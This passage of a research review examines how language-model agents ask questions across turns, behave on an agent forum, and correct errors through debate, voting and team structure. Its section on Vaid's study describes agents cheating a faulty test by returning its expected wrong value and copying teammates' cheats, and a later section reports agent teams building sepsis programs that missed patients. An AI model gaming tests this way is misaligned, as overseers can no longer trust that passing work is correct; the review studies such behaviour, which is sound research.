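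In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models in 2,620 conversations that require tools. Each conversation opens with a vague request, such as asking when a "big game" will take place. The simulated user has a particular sport, team and month in mind but reveals them only if the model asks. Two follow-up requests then build on the conversation. The table shows four of the models.

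| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 25.1% |

All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Opus resolved 69.6% of individual requests and completed all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. If successes were independent, it would complete about 34% of conversations (0.696³), so the 39.8% figure doesn't show that its performance collapses.

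Opus also did slightly better on the second follow-up than on the first, so its performance did not decline steadily. The scoring may exaggerate the drop after the first request, because the model that judged success saw only the tool results for the current request and could mark an agent down for correctly reusing something it had found earlier. Gholami and colleagues did not test the follow-ups as separate, complete requests, so they may simply have been harder than the first request.

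Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. A language model rated how well each agent handled vague requests and corrections, and gave Opus 4.8 an average of 0.91 out of 1, GPT-5.4-mini 0.80 and GPT-4o-mini 0.57. The rating doesn't measure how often agents asked questions, and people agreed only moderately with the quality ratings overall. Still, the low rates of asking that Wu and colleagues found in Llama and GPT-4o probably no longer describe the best models. The newer models in these tests still do worse when information arrives gradually.

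### Changing the habit with training or software

Retraining can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models on examples in which the right response to an incomplete problem was to wait or ask for the missing detail. They then used each model's own behaviour on the complete problem to guide its final answer in the conversation.

On maths problems that arrived in pieces, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it scored when it received all the pieces at once. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method closed 75–100% of the gap between the two conditions. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from the models' behaviour rather than their ability.

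That conclusion fits the results, but they don't show that single-reply scoring created the behaviour. A model could have picked up the habit of answering at once from the text it was first trained on, and later training could remove the habit whatever its origin. The method also teaches the model to hold back and then answer well, rather than rewarding whole conversations. The number of turns stayed at about 5.3, while four of the five models wrote 17–33% less text.

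Liu and colleagues agree that training for helpfulness encourages early answers, but they consider such answers a reasonable response to incomplete requests. They argue that better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the conversation does not contain enough information about what the user means. This argument does not hold for Laban's tasks, because the user has usually supplied every piece of the request by the end of the conversation, and models do well when they receive the same pieces in a list. The success of *Found in Conversation* is further evidence against the argument.

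Their own remedy required no retraining. A second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, guided by rules drawn from earlier failures, and this raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%. A system that retrieved facts from memory helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 56.5%. Forgetting facts therefore explains little of the loss on these tasks.

How a model learns to use its history may matter more. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running summary as parts of a maths problem arrived. These models did better than models trained on the full history, even when tested with the full history.

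Chen, Lin and colleagues found that the format of a conversation can also change how often a model asks useful questions. They examined 18 emotional-support conversations in ordinary chat with reasoning and 18 in the tool-call format, using the same models. The models' questions drew out new information in two of the chat conversations and 13 of the tool-call conversations. The models used what they had learned to give concrete help in the next reply in seven of the tool-call conversations and in none of the chat conversations.

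The researchers picked these scenarios because the tool format improved results in them, so the typical effect is probably smaller. But the models' weights were identical in both formats, so training alone does not determine how often a model asks questions. Training could still contribute, because practice with long tool-using tasks may make models more likely to keep going in that format than in chat.

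### How well the explanation fits a forum

A comment on a Moltbook post is much like a reply to a single prompt. A model that has learned to give complete answers would tend to write comments that state a view and leave nothing to discuss. That would fit the pattern in Moltbook's post titles, where statements outnumber questions by at least eight to one.

In all of the laboratory tasks, though, a user with a goal keeps returning with the next piece of information, and the model fails by answering too soon. On the forum Moltbook, nobody has to return, and an agent that comments on a post usually has no task that depends on the author's answer. Asking too few questions to do a user's task well is also different from abandoning a thread.

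If single-reply training makes agents reluctant to ask questions, a few lines of instructions can apparently undo much of the effect, as when Wilson and colleagues edited one model's personality file.

Even a large increase in questions might not lengthen threads much. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts with questions were 1.8 times as likely to get a response. Suppose the same ratio holds for comments and that one comment in ten now asks a question. The share of comments that get a reply, which Eziz found to be 9.6%, would then rise to 12.4% if half of all comments asked a question, and to 16% if all of them did. In Eziz's Reddit sample, the share was 36.2%. The effect could be larger, since a question addressed to a particular agent may draw more replies than a general one in a post.

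Training can affect an agent's choice only if its software runs the model and shows it the thread. The rough calculation in the previous section suggested that authors have a real chance to reply in about 15% of the threads where others have commented. If better training made them reply every time they could, the share of threads in which the author takes part would rise only from 8.6% to about 15%.

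Ordinary models also keep replying for many turns when software assigns them turns. Training on single replies may therefore explain why many comments don't invite an answer, but it can't explain most of the cases where an agent doesn't return to an exchange.

### An experiment to separate training from software

The most direct test would compare two versions of one model, one trained on rewards for single replies and the other on rewards for whole conversations, with the same examples and the same amount of training. Both versions would run in the same scaffold, with the same feed, memory, timer and instructions. Half of the agents in each group would also get notifications of replies and an instruction to answer them.

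If training is the main cause, the conversation-trained agents should return more often and draw more replies, at least when they can see the thread. If software is the main cause, both versions should rarely return without notifications and often return with them. Both could matter, with training making a difference only after the software has brought the agent back.

None of the studies discussed here runs this test. Wu and colleagues varied the reward and kept the base model the same, but their agents talked to simulated users who always answered. Wan and colleagues put six models through the same forum scenarios and found that they returned at different rates, but those models differ in much more than whether their training scored single replies.

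The experiment would not need to be very large. Researchers would need about 2,000 comments from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reply incidence from 9.6% to 12.4%, or more if many comments came from the same threads. Choosing the reward would be harder, because a forum thread has no user whose goal defines success. Rewarding each additional reply would encourage empty exchanges. The researchers could instead plant errors in some posts and reward agents when the thread ends with a correct answer, however many replies that takes.

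## Experiments on discussion and error correction among agents

Agents in a thread can reach a correct answer in very few messages if one agent objects to the error and another acts on the objection. Experiments on agent teams show how often that works, and how often the agents would have done as well by answering separately and voting.

### A claim, a challenge and a response

The shortest complete correction takes three messages. For example, agent A posts that a clean-up script deletes only temporary files. Agent B replies that the script also deletes saved settings, and names the line that does it. A then checks the line and either corrects the post or shows that B misread the script.

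On Moltbook, few replies challenge a post, and the third message is usually missing because authors seldom comment under their own posts. The error then stays in the post, and agents that load only the post will keep using the script. A never learns of the mistake and may repeat it elsewhere. If B was wrong instead, A doesn't defend the script, and readers may reject it even though it is sound.

The challenge stays on record even if A never returns to answer it. An agent C that loads both A's message and the challenge can check the line in question and decide for itself, and could also post the missing reply. An unanswered challenge can therefore still protect readers, but only those who see it and can tell who is right.

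### Warnings that get no answer

Vaid (2026) measured how well such a challenge protects readers in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and told agents that couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expected. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

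In a team, agents could see what their teammates had submitted. When these submissions included a cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated too. When the team's chat also contained an honest agent's warning that named the faulty test and the rule, only 18 of 84 did, even though the cheater never replied to the warning. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two, so repeating another agent's objection may help.

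Those agents saw the cheat without a label. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the shared record marked it as accepted. Upvotes or approving comments on a forum might have a similar effect to that label, though Vaid did not test this.

Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. One possible explanation, according to Vaid, is that a rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest program can pass. Deleting the rejected code might work better than labelling it, but that remains untested.

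Most of these results come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The agents also had a motive to copy, because the cheat earned a pass. A false claim in a forum post offers no such reward, so it may spread less easily. But Vaid's software put the warning right after the teammates' code, whereas a forum agent sees a challenge only if it loads that part of the thread.

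### Independent answers and shared errors

Agents can also correct errors without talking to each other. If several answer separately and the majority decides, a wrong answer loses whenever most of the others are right. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

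The vote is right 83.7% of the time, and no agent has to return to a thread.

Errors are rarely independent, especially among copies of one model. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) represents this by assuming that, with probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and that otherwise their errors are independent. If each agent is right with probability 0.7, a majority vote of five is right with probability 0.7ρ + 0.837(1 − ρ). With an unlimited number of agents, the vote would always be right when errors are independent, so the probability becomes 0.7ρ + (1 − ρ).

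| ρ | Vote of five | Vote of unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80.3% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

At a ρ of 0.5, five agents lose half of the gain from voting, and adding more agents cannot bring the error rate below 15%. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derived the same kind of floor from a more general model and fitted an extended version to 174,384 votes by 28 language models.

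In practice, a committee of models can lose nearly all of the accuracy that voting should add. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models that were each about 82% accurate at settling prediction markets. Their majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent, but it reached only 82.93%. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases, compared with about 18% expected from independent errors. The paper attributes this mostly to the evidence the models retrieved, which was often ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

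In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion.

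### How discussion makes agents err together

Copying during a discussion can have the same effect as errors that agents share from the start. If all five agents adopt the answer of one randomly chosen member, the group is right 70% of the time and a vote doesn't improve its accuracy. If they adopt the majority's answer, they keep the 83.7% accuracy of a majority vote, but a reader who counts five agreeing agents will overestimate how much support the answer has.

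Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this loss of independence in debates among three copies of a small model. Each agent first answered alone. In later rounds, it read the others' latest answers and reasons and then answered again. In a comparison condition, agents reconsidered the question for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages. The researchers converted the correlation ρ between the agents' results into an effective number of independent voters:

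n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Three agents can count as anywhere from one voter, if they are always right or wrong together, to three, if they are fully independent. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they had at first disagreed, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) between 0.90 and 0.97. Agents that reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

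Answers can be good even when the number of effective voters is low, because agents that usually persuaded one another of the truth would also be right and wrong together. Three rounds of debate slightly improved accuracy over a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 percentage points in two models and by 0.5 in the third, where the gain could be due to chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, so a reader who trusts unanimous answers will accept more wrong ones after a debate.

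Agents often seemed to have settled on a new answer before they wrote any reasons for it. The researchers made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the answers that agents went on to change, 48.5% to 65.4% had already changed at that point, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% when agents reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning in such debates may therefore justify a decision already made. However, the reasons that agents read did influence them. Reading a peer's reasons without the answer shifted the Qwen model's preference about twice as far as reading the answer without the reasons.

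### What an exchange can add

A vote fails when most agents make the same mistake. In the snowball problem from the previous section, four agents that overlook the melting will outvote the one that notices it. One message pointing out the melting could change all four answers. An agent that challenges the others can also give them a fact they never had.

Discussion can spoil correct answers too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the balance. Let p be the share of agents that are right, c the chance that a round corrects a wrong agent, and m the chance that it misleads a right one. Then

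change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pm.

If 70% of agents are right before a discussion, the chance of a wrong agent being corrected (c) is 20%, and the chance of a right agent being misled (m) is 10%, then accuracy changes by 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01. It falls by one percentage point even though c is twice m. For discussion to help, c must be more than about 2.33 times m at 70% accuracy, and more than nine times m at 90%. The formula shows why discussion is riskier for good agents than for poor ones, although it treats c and m as fixed, whereas in a real debate they depend on how many peers are right and how well they argue.

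### Debate compared with voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the same agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions, for debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
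| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting scored higher than debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, however, voting's whole advantage over the two-round debate came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets of questions, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote was still 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. A short debate was not always harmful, but it took more computation than a vote and rarely did better.

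Comparisons that leave out voting make debate look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. In effect, each agent has an urn of balls, with a colour for each possible answer, and answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own. If five agents each start with seven balls for the right answer and three for wrong ones, an average of 3.5 of their five answers will be right. Each urn will then hold an average of 10.5 right balls out of 15, which is still 70%.

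The proof assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent whose answer it reads, and that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. It therefore leaves out new facts and the checking of steps, which are supposed to make a discussion useful. Batra and colleagues found that reasons influence agents more than bare answers do, which suggests that real models don't just count, although persuasive reasons may lead them to wrong answers as well as right ones. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round, as if corrections and new errors cancelled out.

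The researchers then changed the rules so that an agent kept its answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. This version can't be used in practice because it needs the correct answers in advance, but it shows how much debate could improve results if it didn't lead agents to abandon correct answers. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, reached 75.2%, which was higher than ordinary debate but lower than voting.

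### Experiments with more rounds

When debate helps, most of the gain usually comes early. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents debated how to turn written problems into mathematical optimization models. One round raised accuracy on one benchmark from 54.1% to 79.3%. The second and third rounds added little, and on another benchmark accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5% between the second round and the third. On 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found gains up to the fourth round and very little after that.

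Other experiments found no benefit from more rounds. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), extra rounds mostly left accuracy flat, while extra agents generally raised it. *L-MAD* (2026) also found a modest benefit from more agents in legal reasoning, but accuracy fell gradually as the debates got longer. Each extra agent adds a first answer to the vote, which may be why adding agents helps more reliably than adding rounds.

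*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a case of groups losing correct answers. On hard arithmetic problems, the accuracy of one small model, Ministral 8B, fell from 27.7% in the first round to 18.3% in the second. The researchers examined 100 problems that its agents solved by reconsidering alone but not by debating. In 56 of them, most of the ten debaters had been right in the first round. Accuracy also fell, though somewhat later, when the agents received noise instead of their peers' messages, so any additional text may confuse this model.

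Long debates can also look worse than they are. Judging by the figures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups were right in about 90% of debates that ended after one round and 45% of longer ones. But groups probably stop early when they agree, which happens mostly on easy questions, so the gap doesn't show that talking longer caused the errors. The longer debates still produced 61% of the correct answers.

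Agents can change their answers during a debate for reasons other than the debate itself. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 1,040 questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed. When each agent reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. A study without that comparison would wrongly attribute many such changes to the discussion.

Many of these debaters were small models, and more capable ones may argue better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title that debate helps people correct their mistakes but doesn't help weaker models do so.

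### Agents that know different things

If every agent has the same evidence, messages between them can't add information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this, but notes that messages may still help a model make better use of the evidence it already has. Discussion should therefore help most when agents hold different evidence.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used 65 tasks called HiddenBench to test how well agents reason together when each has different information. In one task, four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that both towns can offer help. Each agent also knows one of four other facts: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about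 to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns, but no agent can work that out alone.

Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly in 0.8% of cases on the first three tasks. Discussion raised this to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when an agent had all the facts from the start. Groups of people improved from 12.5% to 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about 31% of the gap between initial and fully informed accuracy for GPT-4.1, and 54% for people.

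Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Part of that difference comes from task selection, because the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time without them. The agents could use a fact once someone had stated it, but they mostly failed to ask what the others knew, and they settled too early on the option that the shared facts favoured.

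Longer discussions did not solve the problem, and larger groups did worse, but a structured way of communicating improved results substantially. *Consilience* (2026) also argues that adding agents or rounds isn't enough, and that the software has to decide when to draw out missing evidence or challenge a weak conclusion. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with split evidence, debaters did worse than both random guessing and agents that received messages with mismatched content. Agents with different information have a reason to talk, but they may still not share what they know.

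### Claims that another agent can check

A dispute is easier to settle if an agent can test the claim, for example by running a script or recalculating a figure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that checking helps. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require several steps and tool use. Agents in independent teams never communicate. In centralized teams, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results, and in decentralized teams the agents debate one another. Hybrid teams combine a coordinator with some direct discussion.

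| Structure | Average success | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The error factor of 17 for independent teams is an estimate of how much extra work their coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced along the way. It does not mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. For failures on the task itself, the paper gives factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent teams and about 1 for the others. The poor result for independent teams is also not evidence against voting, because the software joined their outputs without comparing them.

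Teams in which a coordinator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%. Kim and colleagues think structured numerical answers made checking easier there. Centralized teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. But much of that gain probably came from dividing up the research, since independent teams gained 57% without any discussion.

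At planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team performed worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Across the benchmarks, adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. One possible reason, based on the formula for a round of discussion, is that a more accurate agent has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that could become wrong. Kim and colleagues instead emphasize that coordination uses up text that the agents could have used for the task.

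### Someone responsible for the result

An agent may notice an error and still leave it for someone else to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

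The researchers compared how teams and single agents resolved this conflict. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 for two other models.

Giving the agents more ways to talk did not reliably close the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Reviews of each programmer's work failed, whether a dedicated reviewer, the other programmers or the manager did them, and so did reviews focused on safety. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety also failed.

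Teams did much better when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and authorized to change any file. The most reliable set-up combined this lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and it brought teams back to the level of single agents across the models.

The researchers then looked at whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing and discovery reduced the difference to 16.8 points, and also adjusting for attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. Most of the reduction therefore came from whether an agent tried to fix the problem. This is partly to be expected, because an attempted fix is so close to the outcome itself. But it also suggests that a team can find and discuss an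 error without fixing it.

The results were less consistent on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. The lead and the specification together brought most models close to the single-agent level, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below it. Both tasks measure how agents trade safety against another goal. In the sepsis task, for example, a program that treats every patient would catch every case, but at a cost of $4,000 per patient. Making such trade-offs isn't quite the same as correcting a false claim.

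Any agent on a forum can object to a post, but no agent is responsible for making sure that someone deals with the objection. The post's author is the obvious candidate but is usually absent. A platform could assign an agent in each community to check challenges, ask for missing evidence and attach a correction to the original post. Srinivasan and colleagues give some reason to think this would work better than asking all agents to reply more often, provided that the assigned agent can change what later readers see.
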